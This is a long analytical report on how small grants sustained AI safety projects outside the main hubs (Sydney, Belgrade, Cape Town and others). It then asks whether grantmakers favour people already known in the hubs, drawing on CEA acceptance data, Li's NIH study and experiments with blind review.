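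Wang also had contacts in the hubs. She had worked for Epoch AI and helped organize a symposium at Constellation in Berkeley, and one of SAIGE's advisers had worked for MATS. A funder in California could therefore check her record almost as easily as one in Berlin. A better test of the GTR fund would be a German applicant without such contacts whom other funders had overlooked.

That test will need more data than either funder has published. For the GTR fund, the most useful figures would be applications and grants by country, because a high share of German grants could simply mean that most applicants were German. Foresight labels its grantees by node, but the labels can mislead. Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* lists her 2026 grant, of an undisclosed amount, under San Francisco, so a count by node would place it in a hub. But the grant is for SAIGE's fellowship, and SAIGE plans to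 hold a residential one in Berlin.

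## What small grants did for five projects far from the hubs

A small grant is a lifeline only if the project would have stopped without it. A single project's history can sometimes show whether this was the case, which a program's totals can't. The five projects below are listed roughly in order of how much they seem to have depended on the small grants.

| Project | Place | Small grants or gifts | Other money at the time |
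|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Sydney | $150,000 in April 2026 | none reported |
| Apart Research | remote | $115,000 from regrantors in June 2025 | gifts through its own website |
| Belgrade AI Safety | Belgrade | several thousand dollars from late 2023 | the founder's own |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town | $2,530 in 2025 | $130,000 paid or pledged |
| Condor Camp South Africa | South Africa, with organizers from Brazil | $656 in 2024 | $50,000 committed |

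### Lyptus Research

In 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer in the Blue Mountains near Sydney, was spending part of his week studying how well AI models can hack. He used a method from METR, in Berkeley, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor who works at METR, asked Peters to post a proposal and then paid the full amount he requested, $32,000 for three months of work at four days a week.

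Becker gives his reasons in the comments on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Peters excited Becker's colleagues more than any other outsider building directly on METR's work, but he seemed able to spend only about a day and a half a week on it for lack of money.

It is less clear that Peters needed Becker's help. He had already applied to a British alignment fund and was preparing an application to Open Philanthropy's career program, and he promised to withdraw if another grant covered his needs. The $32,000 may therefore have replaced a larger funder's money, though it at least let him start sooner.

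Becker followed it with $41,000 for a bigger study, and Peters brought in two colleagues, Jack Payne and Slava Chalnev. In April 2026 they published a comparison of AI models with ten professional security practitioners. They had shelved a part of the plan about how models choose when to attack. By Peters's rough accounts, the published study cost about $70,000 and his earlier move into the field cost another $20,000. The two grants came to $73,000, and Peters used his own money until a later grant covered the shortfall.

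Lyptus Research had run out of money, and it then asked for $100,000 in bridge funding in *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*. This was enough to pay three people for two months while the group registered as an Australian charity and wrote larger applications. It included $20,000 of back pay for Peters, covering February to mid-April. Becker gave the full amount and soon added $50,000, the last of his budget.

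Of the five projects, this one needed its grant most. The team had overspent, its founder had gone unpaid for more than two months, and all $150,000 came from one person. The only past funding Lyptus listed was Becker's two earlier grants. Without the bridge funding, the three would probably have had to look for other work within weeks, though Peters might have found another donor if Becker had turned him down.

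Becker thought the request was too small. He wanted Peters to stop spending time on fundraising and suggested starting the conversation at around $500,000, although he would not yet have been comfortable giving that much. A series of small grants lets the funder look at the results of each before paying for the next. But Peters had to make three requests in about eight months, and Becker had to review them.

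Peters replied with two plans for the next six months, at $300,000 and $600,000. The larger one would pay for a senior researcher and for tests in which people and AI models attack real companies that have agreed to it. Hiring two professionals for such a test costs about $30,000 a week. With $300,000, Lyptus Research would more likely choose cheaper studies. A tight budget tends to push a team away from its most ambitious ideas, and this drawback of small grants doesn't show up in a count of projects kept alive.

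Becker could not pay for either plan, so he contacted other funders and hoped his public comments would serve as evidence. If the team kept to its original budget, the $150,000 would have lasted until about late July 2026. Lyptus was still working in Sydney that summer, but its project page has no update after April and does not mention a larger grant.

Becker thought the published study was good, with reasonable estimates, and that it compared well with similar work by Britain's AI Security Institute. But he guessed that the newest models could already complete all of its tasks, which would mean the study was becoming outdated almost as soon as it was published.

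A much smaller grant may have helped bring the team together. Peters, Payne, Chalnev and a future board member had been working separately at the Sydney AI Safety Space, a shared office that now claims some of the credit for Lyptus. The office's predecessor got $5,167 through Manifund in early 2025. The regrantor paid the full request because it was small and the organizers urgently needed the office for the next two months. A donor fund gave $38,000 that June, and Brayden McLean of Anthropic gave $10,000 a year later.

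The office now wants to make its own grants, of about $4,300 each, to people it sees at work every day. It gives Peters's early research as an example of what it would have funded. He was working a day and a half a week, so an extra six weeks' pay could have made a real difference to him, months before anyone in Berkeley offered money.

### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in more than 50 locations and helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into published papers. Of the five projects, it is the least certain to count as outside the hubs, because it works mainly online and its Manifund proposal doesn't list where its staff live. By 2025 it had already been running for two and a half years, with earlier support from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants, and had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months.

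That money was due to run out in June 2025. Apart asked for $954,800 to keep eight staff and its programs going for a year, or about $80,000 a month. It also explained what less would buy:

- $120,000 would keep the organization in existence, but it would have to cut staff and all its programs.
- $238,700 would pay for three more months of research and events.
- $477,400 would last until the end of the year.

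Apart Research's appeal on Manifund started slowly. It had raised $346 of the $10,000 minimum it needed to receive anything when a former hackathon participant posted *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The participant had donated, but asked why an organization with eight staff had no reserves and whether it had grown too fast.

Apart Research more or less agreed. It had expanded on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, but that didn't happen in 2025. In its advice to other fundraisers, it also wrote that it should have kept better track of shortfalls at the foundations it relied on.

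In June the regrantor Richard Ngo gave Apart $100,000. He thought hands-on experiments were probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart seemed to run them very well. Ryan Kidd added $10,000, Gavin Leech $5,000 and Nuño Sempere $50. Other donors brought the total on Manifund to about $135,000. Leech liked Apart's results and compared the organization to four other groups that introduce newcomers to the field, including BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. He wrote that three of the four also struggled to get money from institutions.

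At the planned rate of spending, $135,000 would last a little over seven weeks. It was just enough to reach Apart's first target, which meant cutting every program, but Apart did not cut them all. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes an event that Apart held with BlueDot and a Cambridge group in April 2026, with more than 100 teams expected. Apart has also run a research sprint on digital minds, with a site in Cape Town.

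Apart must therefore have raised more elsewhere, become much cheaper to run, or both. It was also taking donations through its own website at the time, and unless we know that total, we can't work out what would have happened without Ngo's grant. The grant arrived in the month when Apart's funding was due to end, so it could have prevented immediate layoffs, but it cannot have paid for the following year.

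The appeal also led to changes in leadership. Esben Kran, a co-founder, became chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and his main task was to find a permanent successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization. Apart Research said it was reorganizing and planned to hold its sprints more often. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum explained how it would use extra money to grow.

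### The office in Belgrade

Serbia lets many Western citizens stay for three months in every six without a visa, and Russian and Chinese researchers can stay almost indefinitely if they cross the border once a month. Dušan Nešić, who founded Effective Altruism Serbia, thought this made Belgrade a good base for AI safety researchers who couldn't easily stay in Britain or the European Union. He found a three-room office for about €550 a month. According to *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*, an individual donor paid for the first three months, from August to October 2023.

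The hub officially opened at the end of that period. Nešić (2023) announced in *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening* that a full-time place would cost €150 a month, about half the usual price in Belgrade, with subsidies for those who needed them.

Around the end of 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund gave the minimum Nešić had asked for on the site. Chen explained in the comments on Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers* that the office seemed good value and had benefited two people he respected, Gavin Leech and a colleague. Another regrantor, Renan Araujo, relied on the same two people without asking them directly.

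Nešić's reply shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. He was not sure how much the pair had used the office, which wasn't fully set up when they came. He thought they had benefited mainly from being in a country where both could work while waiting to return to the European Union or for an American visa. That supports his case for Belgrade, but it is little evidence of whether the office was useful.

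Use remained low. Nešić had hoped for about five people at any time, but by mid-2024 only one researcher was there most days. Two events and a visit had fallen through. There were some successes:

- One regular had applied to MATS and was being considered for a job at Timaeus.
- Another worked there for about two months and went on to a research fellowship.
- A team drafting an AI safety law for Serbia met there about once a month.

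Nešić also found that academics and politicians took him more seriously because he had a physical office to offer.

That summer the rent money ran out and Nešić paid the difference himself. Chen gave another $1,100, just under two months' rent, but worried that small sums might keep the office open without letting it grow. The problem was a lack of staff, since Nešić had a full-time job elsewhere and volunteers could spare only a few hours a month to find tenants. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund, supported his Serbian group but declined to pay for the office.

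Manifund's ledger lists the gifts he lived on: eleven of between $20 and $300, totaling $1,023, and one of $5,000, made around the start of 2025. The $5,000 alone would cover the rent for about eight months. A withdrawal of $7,173 followed in late 2025.

These gifts helped, but "lifeline" is too strong. The office had already survived a gap because its founder could cover the low rent, although he warned that he could not do so for long. It needed money for a part-time manager, whose salary would have been far more than the rent. Nobody gave that much through Manifund, and Belgrade AI Safety has posted no progress report there since 2024.

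Nešić founded ENAIS, one of the groups Lightspeed Grants had funded, and worked in operations at PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships. Several of the office's early guests came from PIBBSS or Timaeus. His connections brought the office visitors and small donations, but no large funder.

### The fellowship in Cape Town

By 2025 Nešić was also advising a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa. Like the Belgrade office, it offered low costs and fewer visa problems, but it had much stronger backing. More than 1,000 people applied, and the program had money for six fellows.

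The organizers wanted 12 to 15 fellows, at about $20,500 each. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, they already had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work together. They then asked the public to fund up to nine more fellows, for about $184,500.

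Hyams, the founder of AI Safety South Africa, received $2,530 from the public in three gifts of $2,500, $20 and $10. The total was about an eighth of the cost of one fellow.

The $2,530 gift probably did not release the foundation's $100,000 pledge. The foundation had promised the money on condition that the team found another $35,000, so a small gift that completed that sum could have released the full pledge. However, the organizers expected the foundation to drop the condition.

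The program ran from January to April 2026. Hyams called it a great success, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* is similarly positive. Hyams and the foundation both helped to run or fund the program, but the fellows' research posters are public, so outsiders can judge the work.

The organization had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and had won $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute to study how to evaluate AI models. Before that, Hyams had led a team of four that completed four paid bounty tasks for the same institute. These bounties work a little like BlueDot's staged grants, because the funder sees finished work before it risks a large sum, and nobody has to live in London to do the work.

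Small grants had reached South Africa earlier too. According to Longterm Wiki, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $12,000 in January 2023 for four months of independent research and local field-building, including reading groups and hackathons. How much of Cape Town's current AI safety work grew out of such grants is hard to say.

### Condor Camp in South Africa

The Condor Initiative had run three residential camps in Brazil, where university students learned about AI safety and planned their careers. In 2024 it wanted to hold a week-long camp in South Africa with a Cape Town group that would support the students afterwards. It had already committed $50,000 of the budget of about $70,000, and asked for $25,000 on Manifund.

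It got $656 in matched donations, which Medina, the initiative's director, later withdrew. The camp took place that November with 24 participants. The organizers put its cost at $61,004, though the items they listed add up to about $66,400. The $656 was about 1% of either total, or about a quarter of the cost per participant.

The South African camp would clearly have gone ahead without the $656 that donors gave on Manifund, because the people who paid for it evidently thought it was worth holding. The Condor team had money before it posted the request, and its costs turned out lower than planned. It also had a large funder. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024) records a grant of $652,465 for the Brazilian camps, almost a thousand times the Manifund total.

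The shortfall may still have kept the team from funding projects that participants would start after the camp. The team had planned to spend $8,000 on them, but its list of expenses has no such item. The team doesn't explain why, so the money may instead have come from elsewhere, or the team may have changed its mind.

Participants went on to found the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. A third of them applied for entry-level positions, and all who did passed the first screening, though only 8% got further. Two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group.

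Condor Camp surveyed participants before and after the week. The number who named a lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the field fell from 15 to 8, but the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Perhaps they had learned enough about AI safety careers to realize they would need funding.

The organizers also tried to find out what difference their camps made. At their most recent camp in Brazil, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. People who have just enjoyed a free week tend to be generous judges, but this is the right question to ask them. Whether a particular grant mattered is a separate question, because a camp can change someone's career even if the last $656 in its budget made no difference.

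### First funders and later grants

As far as the record shows, no funder in the five histories chose a complete stranger from a set of applications. Becker knew Peters's work through his colleagues and approached him. The Cooperative AI Foundation was a partner in the Cape Town fellowship and already supported a PhD student on its team. Open Philanthropy had backed Condor in 2023, before giving it a much larger grant.

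The other two are less clear. Chen trusted two people who had stayed in Belgrade, and one couple who looked at Nešić's proposal liked it partly because one of them had met him through work. The first donor to the office is anonymous. Apart's regrantors wrote about its results rather than any personal ties, but by then thousands of people had taken part in its events, and one had taken a job at METR.

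Most of these links came from work that people in the hubs could read or use. Peters had extended a method that METR cared about, so he didn't need to have lived in Berkeley. A researcher in Lagos could do the same, but only in subjects that a hub organization follows, and this route wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to rent an office in Belgrade.

The two largest sums also depended on a regrantor's willingness to spend most of a budget on one recipient. Ngo gave Apart $100,000 of the $120,000 he spent in the 2025 program. Peters and Lyptus received $223,000 from Becker over four grants, almost two thirds of everything Becker gave. A committee might have split the same money among ten teams. As the Belgrade office found, one donor like this is worth more to an organization with salaries to pay than ten who each give a little.

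Examples of a small first grant leading to a larger one from another funder are harder to find, and none of these projects grew the way Timaeus did. The clearest example is the Sydney office, which received $5,167 and then $38,000 within months. Lyptus went from $32,000 to $150,000, but all of it came from Becker. In Cape Town and at Condor Camp, the large funders had committed before the public gave anything.

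### Projects that left little behind

These five projects are easier to follow than most because each had someone with a reason to keep posting updates, such as wanting another grant. Projects that close have nobody left to report on them, so histories like these make small grants look more successful than they are. Fixed Point, a shared space elsewhere in Europe, appears in the Belgrade account only because Nešić mentioned that it had recently had to close, which he hoped would strengthen his own next application.

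Unfunded projects leave even less evidence. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* asked for $2,500 to run monthly training and mentoring for people new to the field. Four weeks before its February 2026 deadline, it had raised nothing. The request was smaller than Lyptus's budget for two months of cloud computing. If the series never took place, its absence would be evidence of a lack of money, but not of what the training would have achieved.

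A grant can also appear successful but leave almost no record of its effects. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended funding a two-day workshop for Europeans in the effective altruism movement who were interested in AI governance careers. Alex Lintz and collaborators from a Zürich group had proposed it. In a one-sentence explanation, the fund's managers said they agreed that the field was hard to enter and found the plan promising. They didn't mention whether they knew the organizers or whether anyone else might have paid. The workshop could have started several careers or none, and only the people who attended could tell.

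## Do the decisions favour people already known in the hubs?

In the five histories above, most of the money came from funders who knew the recipient's work or trusted someone who did. Critics of AI safety funding see the same pattern in lists of grants, where names from Berkeley and London keep recurring, and conclude that the hubs look after their own. That charge can mean several things:

- People in the hubs apply more often.
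- Funders invite them to apply more often.
- Grantmakers find them easier to vet.
- Grantmakers prefer them to strangers who look just as good on the evidence.

Only the last of these is favouritism in the ordinary sense, and the problems need different remedies. Advertising a fund in Nairobi helps if nobody there has heard of it, but not if a grantmaker reads the applications from Nairobi and then funds a friend instead.

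### Why a list of grants cannot settle it

Suppose a fund makes ten grants, six to people in the hubs and four to people elsewhere. Any of these invented histories could have produced that list:

| What happened | Hub applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hub residents applied more | 60 applied, 6 funded | 40 applied, 4 funded |
| The fund invited hub residents | 60 applied (half by invitation), 6 funded | 40 applied, 4 funded |
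| Hub applicants had better plans | 30 applied, 6 good, 6 funded | 70 applied, 4 good, 4 funded |
| Hub applicants were easier to vet | 30 applied, 9 good, 6 confirmed, 6 funded | 70 applied, 21 good, 4 confirmed, 4 funded |
| The fund preferred hub applicants | 30 applied, 9 good, 9 confirmed, 6 funded | 70 applied, 21 good, 21 confirmed, 4 funded |

Here "good" means that the project deserved a grant, and "confirmed" means that the grantmaker managed to establish this.

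If six of ten grants go to applicants in the hubs, the list of recipients alone doesn't show whether those applicants had a higher success rate than others. With 60 hub applicants and 40 others, both groups have a success rate of 10%. With 30 and 70, the rates are 20% and 5.7%, so a hub applicant is three and a half times as likely to get a grant.

Knowing the success rates would narrow the possible explanations, but 20% and 5.7% are equally consistent with better plans, easier vetting and a preference for people already known in the hubs. Distinguishing between these would require knowing how the grantmaker scored each plan before learning who sent it, which referees they could reach, and how long they spent on each application. It would also help to record applicants' ties to the hubs separately from their addresses.

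Later results are another possible check. If the weakest non-hub projects a fund accepted did clearly better than the weakest hub projects it accepted, the fund probably demanded more from people outside the hubs. The comparison has to use borderline cases, because a couple of brilliant projects in Berkeley would raise the hub average without showing what standard the fund applied.

Few funders publish enough data for any of this. *Announcing Trace* describes a Manifund database of more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. The database leaves out rejected applications, so it supplies only the equivalent of the ten names. An overall success rate, such as the 37.4% that Bergal reports for the Long-Term Future Fund, accounts for rejections but doesn't show which applicants were rejected.

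UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives more detail for its Alignment Project, which pays for research on controlling advanced AI. The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A count by country at each stage would make it fairly easy to see where applicants from outside the hubs drop out.

Anyone could try the same with the grantmaking.ai round, because its applications were mostly public. They would need to count where all 581 applications came from, as well as where the 33 winners live. Suppose 11 winners were outside the hubs. If 190 of the applications came from outside the hubs, the success rates would be about the same, at 5.8% for non-hub applications and 5.6% for the rest. If 380 did, the rates would be 2.9% and 10.9%.

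The mix of applicants can also change from one call to the next. European AI Fund's *What we've learned from the 2022 Open Call* reports 143 applications from across Europe, whereas organizations in Britain, Germany and Belgium had dominated the call a year earlier. If the fund's grants had spread out in the same way, that would not have shown that its reviewers had become fairer.

### Community-building grants from 2017 to 2019

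The most detailed attempt to measure network bias in this part of philanthropy dates from late 2019 and concerns a neighboring field. An anonymous critic classified the grants that three effective altruism programs had made for "community building", a loose category that covered local groups, online forums and some philosophy. The critic disclosed having applied unsuccessfully to at least one such program.

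The critic sorted recipients by their ties as well as their addresses. An Oxford graduate who used a grant to study at Harvard counted as part of the Oxford, Cambridge and London network. That makes sense for a study of networks, since old contacts remain useful after a move. However, the critic checked for ties to those three cities first, then to the rest of Europe, then to the Bay Area, and put only people with none of these under "rest of the world". Someone with equally strong ties to Oxford and Nairobi therefore counted as Oxford, which makes the British share look larger.

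On this measure, just over half of the money went to people or projects close to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% went to Europe as a whole. The programs differed a good deal:

- Community Building Grants, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran from Oxford, paid the staff of local groups. European groups got 89.5% of the funded positions, but groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London got only 24%. About two thirds of the positions were in places like Geneva, Norway and the Czech Republic, which are outside the hubs as defined here.
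- EA Grants, which CEA's Bay Area staff mostly ran, gave 56% of the community money in its first round to rationality projects in the Bay Area and 27% to philosophy projects connected with Oxford.
- The Meta Fund, with four of its five managers in London, gave mostly to organizations in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

Joan Gass, then CEA's managing director, replied with acceptance rates, which a list of grants doesn't show. Community Building Grants had accepted 80% of British applications, 60% of those from the rest of Europe, 50% from the Bay Area, 80% from elsewhere in the United States, and 65% to 70% from the rest of the world. The Bay Area had the lowest rate, and the rest of the world did slightly better than Europe outside Britain. Gass gave no separate rates for Asia or Africa, so it's unclear how applicants there fared. By the critic's count, nearly all the funded positions outside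 Europe were in North America and none were in Asia. The critic accepted that Europe got so many positions largely because so many Europeans had applied.

The program's leader admitted to not having a good answer for why they applied. Publicity may be part of the reason. CEA announced one round in a forum post on January 31, 2019, with a deadline of February 18 and a budget of $150,000, then awarded $463,000. The $150,000 didn't include renewals, but CEA didn't explain that in the announcement. A group in Jakarta that saw the post in time could easily have decided it wasn't worth applying.

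According to Gass's reply, the program's leader had already talked to about half of the applicants, if only for ten minutes. CEA accepted 70% of those applicants and 50% of the others, so having met the decision-maker mattered more than living in a hub.

Even that gap may not reflect favouritism. CEA suggested that people who had spoken to the program's leader better understood what would suit the program. Some of those who were told their plan was unsuitable presumably never applied. The figures are also one person's estimates and may be based on few applicants. If there were 40 applicants, the gap would be 14 successes out of 20 against 10 out of 20, which could easily be chance.

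CEA's smallest grants were much more widely spread than its salary funding, even though it had the same contacts. In 2019 it gave local groups about $83,000 for running costs and small projects, with 53% going to the United States, only 21% to Europe and 20% to Asia. Different groups may have applied for this money, but a few hundred dollars for a retreat also requires much less trust than a year's salary, so it matters less whether the funder knows the organizer.

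Commenters objected that funding should be expected to go where the people are. Half of all effective altruism groups were in Europe, and those groups had about 62% of all group participants. Many of the most committed organizers had also moved to a hub because the work was there. The critic wondered whether this was partly circular, since more funding elsewhere might have kept some of them at home. Another commenter compared grantmakers to venture capitalists, who rely on networks even though they have strong financial reasons to find good companies anywhere. The comparison is limited because a company can move to San Francisco to be near investors, but a local group in Lagos can't move to be near grantmakers.

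A Meta Fund manager reviewed a year of the fund's early-stage grants and found that most had gone to people the fund had met through its application process, not to existing acquaintances. The manager also thought the fund already set a slightly lower bar for distant projects. The check was quick and the manager had a stake in the result, but any fund could repeat it properly in an afternoon.

### A manager's address and a manager's friends

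The Long-Term Future Fund faced a simpler version of the complaint in 2019. A commenter believed that at least three of its four grantmakers lived in the Bay Area and so probably knew the same people. Oliver Habryka disagreed, replying that the fund had deliberately chosen people whose networks did not overlap and that only Habryka lived in the Bay Area full time. According to Habryka, the others lived in Australia, Washington and Hong Kong, except for one who traveled constantly.

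The reply refutes the factual claim but doesn't address the worry behind it, because a manager can live in Hong Kong and still get most of their information from friends in Berkeley. The person who ran a round of EA Grants in 2018 lived in Fort Worth, Texas, and conceded that their network probably had some of the geographic biases the critic described, though for more complex reasons than where they lived. None of the places Habryka listed was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so probably none of the five managers would have known an applicant from those regions.

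The same is true of later programs, such as Lightspeed Grants, that chose evaluators partly for their networks. A wide network helps the people in it. Five networks may not reach many more people than one if they overlap, and they probably overlapped a lot in 2019 because the field was small.

### What the critics say

Some critics object most to how informal the decisions are. One of them spent five years refereeing applications for homelessness services in about 30 US counties before running a US AI policy group. Each of those applications got points under a written rubric. A rehousing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for getting its clients health insurance, and up to two for helping them increase their income. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the results.

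According to this critic, most applications for AI governance work are judged without written criteria. The critic sent a draft to five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and none of the corrections they sent back changed this point. The critic argues that without written criteria, a grantmaker who likes an applicant can find reasons to fund them without noticing the bias. With a rubric, the same grantmaker would have to write down something false, which most people in charitable work would be reluctant to do. The critic had a personal grievance, having built up an organization without ever learning what results its donors expected. The complaint is still fair, and the problem would be worse for an applicant who couldn't ask a grantmaker informally.

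A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* thought many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers because the field is so small. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it, but a bigger issue than Lightcone's fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's last grants. Lightcone had waived those fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, because Habryka had a role in both Lightcone and the fund, and the commenter approved of the waiver.

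A May 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued on behalf of practitioners in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo. It claimed that funders often ask whether channels they already trust can verify someone's work, rather than whether the work is valuable. According to the essay, this filters out people who draft governance frameworks or teach AI literacy without a salary or an institution, and a large influx of new money will go to those who already have funding. The essay contains no data and no examples of rejected applicants, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

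Individual cases are more concrete, but neither AI Safety Nigeria's appeal on Manifund nor the wastewater applicant whose answer from Lightspeed Grants bounced proves favoritism. Showing favoritism would require finding a similar plan that was funded for someone in a hub, or a referee in Lagos whom a grantmaker had declined to call.

### Why a fair grantmaker might still choose acquaintances

Grantmakers reply that knowing an applicant is a form of evidence. A former colleague knows things that can't be learned from an application form, such as whether the applicant finishes projects, takes criticism and spends money sensibly. One manager of an effective altruism fund wrote that people inside the community, or with credentials that are easy to assess, take much less time to evaluate than unconnected applicants. The manager added that too much insularity would probably be bad for the community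 in the long run and that the balance was hard to find.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) modelled how this kind of knowledge and bias together affect reviewers' recommendations. The model assumes that a committee will reject an average application, so a reviewer has to make a positive case for funding it. A reviewer gets a clearer signal of quality when the work is close to their own, but also gets some personal benefit, B, from seeing such work funded. If U is the value of spending the money elsewhere, the reviewer recommends an unrelated application when its expected quality is above U, and a related one when its expected quality is above U − B.

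Some invented numbers show what follows. Let average quality be 50 and U be 60. Two applicants both have a true quality of 75, but one is an acquaintance and the other a stranger. The grantmaker's information about the acquaintance is good, so their estimate moves 90% of the way from the average to the truth, while for the stranger it moves only 30%:

Acquaintance: 50 + 0.9 × 25 = 72.5

Stranger: 50 + 0.3 × 25 = 57.5

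When B is zero, the grantmaker funds the acquaintance and rejects the equally good stranger because of poor information. If B is 5, an acquaintance needs an expected quality of only 55. Because of this favoritism, an acquaintance estimated at 57 gets a grant that a stranger estimated at 59 does not.

Information can also count against acquaintances. If both applicants had a true quality of 55, a well-informed and unbiased grantmaker would rate the acquaintance at 54.5 and reject them as well. Li's test can separate information from bias because better information should help good applicants whom the reviewers know and hurt weak ones, while bias should help them all.

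Li tested the model on almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get more citations, she compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of committee members had cited. Some of those members served four-year terms, and others were temporary. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but the long-serving members had more influence.

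Researchers often apply for these grants with nearly finished work and publish it whatever the committee decides, so Li could also measure the quality of rejected applications. She matched application titles to later papers by the same person and looked at how often others cited those papers.

Each additional long-serving member with a tie to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to about 20.6%. An increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would have the same effect. Reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area. If the committees had treated related applicants as unrelated, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concludes more cautiously that the benefits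 of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues argue that the distance between a reviewer's expertise and a proposal systematically affects the evaluation. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers judged proposals more harshly when the work was closer to their own. Specialists may see more flaws in a plan but forgive them when they know whose plan it is, which would reconcile this finding with Li's result. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways.

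Li's study supports both sides of the argument about small AI safety grants, because it shows that experts can be biased and still worth listening to. But the balance between bias and expertise could easily be different for these grants. Li's reviewers had at least cited the applicant's work, whereas a grantmaker in Berkeley may know an applicant from parties or a shared house, which reveals less about their research and probably creates more loyalty. An NIH committee has dozens of members who can outvote an enthusiast, while a regrantor decides alone. The unrelated applicants at the NIH were also mostly established scientists with publications that reviewers could assess. A first-time organizer in Manila may have almost no track record.

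The study also measures only the quality of the work that committees chose from the applications they received. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she imagines a student at a rural institution who sees a clubby field and never enters it. If people in Nairobi stop applying because they expect to lose, a fund's records will show only that hub residents apply more, so a low number of applications from Nairobi doesn't rule out bias by the funder.

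### Rubrics and blind reading

A written rubric would help strangers understand what a funder wants and would expose some lazy decisions, but it is less clear that it would change who gets money. In the first round of EA Grants, staff rejected 413 of 722 applications at the start, then used a rubric to score the rest on track record, values and plans, weighting each by how well it was supposed to predict success. In that round, 83% of the community money went to Bay Area rationality projects and Oxford-connected philosophy. A rubric that gives points for track record and values will favor people who have had a chance to build a record the funder recognizes and who share its outlook.

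The NIH had a similar experience. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists won funding for 16.1% of their applications to its main grant program, and white scientists for 29.3%. In 2009 the agency began having reviewers score five criteria separately, partly to curb bias. Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap in NIH Grant* reports that from 2014 to 2016 Black applicants still got worse preliminary scores than white applicants, on average, on all five. These scores fully accounted for the gap in overall scores. Scoring the criteria separately did not remove the gap, though this doesn't establish how much of the gap was bias.

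A better rubric for small grants would reward evidence that applicants can produce wherever they live, such as a finished experiment with public code or a meetup where half the people came back the following month. BlueDot's staged grants for course projects worked somewhat like this, although BlueDot now also tells applicants that active members of the community have better chances.

Hiding names is a more direct way to reduce the influence of reputation, and there is better evidence for it. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025) describes an experiment with 245 reviewers and 657 papers submitted to a conference. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, with both the reviewers and the papers assigned at random. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and those from outside the top 20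 institutions. The reviewers read only an abstract and a two-page summary, so their task was closer to reading a short grant application than to ordinary peer review. A similar experiment at a 2017 computer science conference found that reviewers who could see names favoured authors from top universities and companies.

In another experiment, described in The Scientist's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, researchers replaced the applicants' names on 48 NIH proposals with invented ones that suggested a white or Black man or woman, then sent the proposals to reviewers. The names made no detectable difference. But all 48 proposals had actually won funding, and a name may matter more when a proposal is borderline. The experiment was also about race and gender, whereas an AI safety grantmaker is more likely to respond to a familiar person or a well-known program.

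A fund has to know whom it is paying and whether they can do the work, so it can't make the whole decision blind. But it could have a reviewer score the plan with the applicant's name, city and employer hidden, then score it again with them visible. This would take a few extra minutes per application and produce the missing data, because the fund could see whose scores rise once the name appears. If people with hub ties gained ten points on average and everyone else gained two, the fund could check whether their later results justified the difference.

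Blind reading also disadvantages some outsiders. A self-taught programmer in Manila who has built two excellent open-source tools would want the reader to know about them straight away, but naming them would reveal who the applicant is. A blind first reading would suit applications based on a research plan better than those that rely mainly on past work.

### Conflicts of interest

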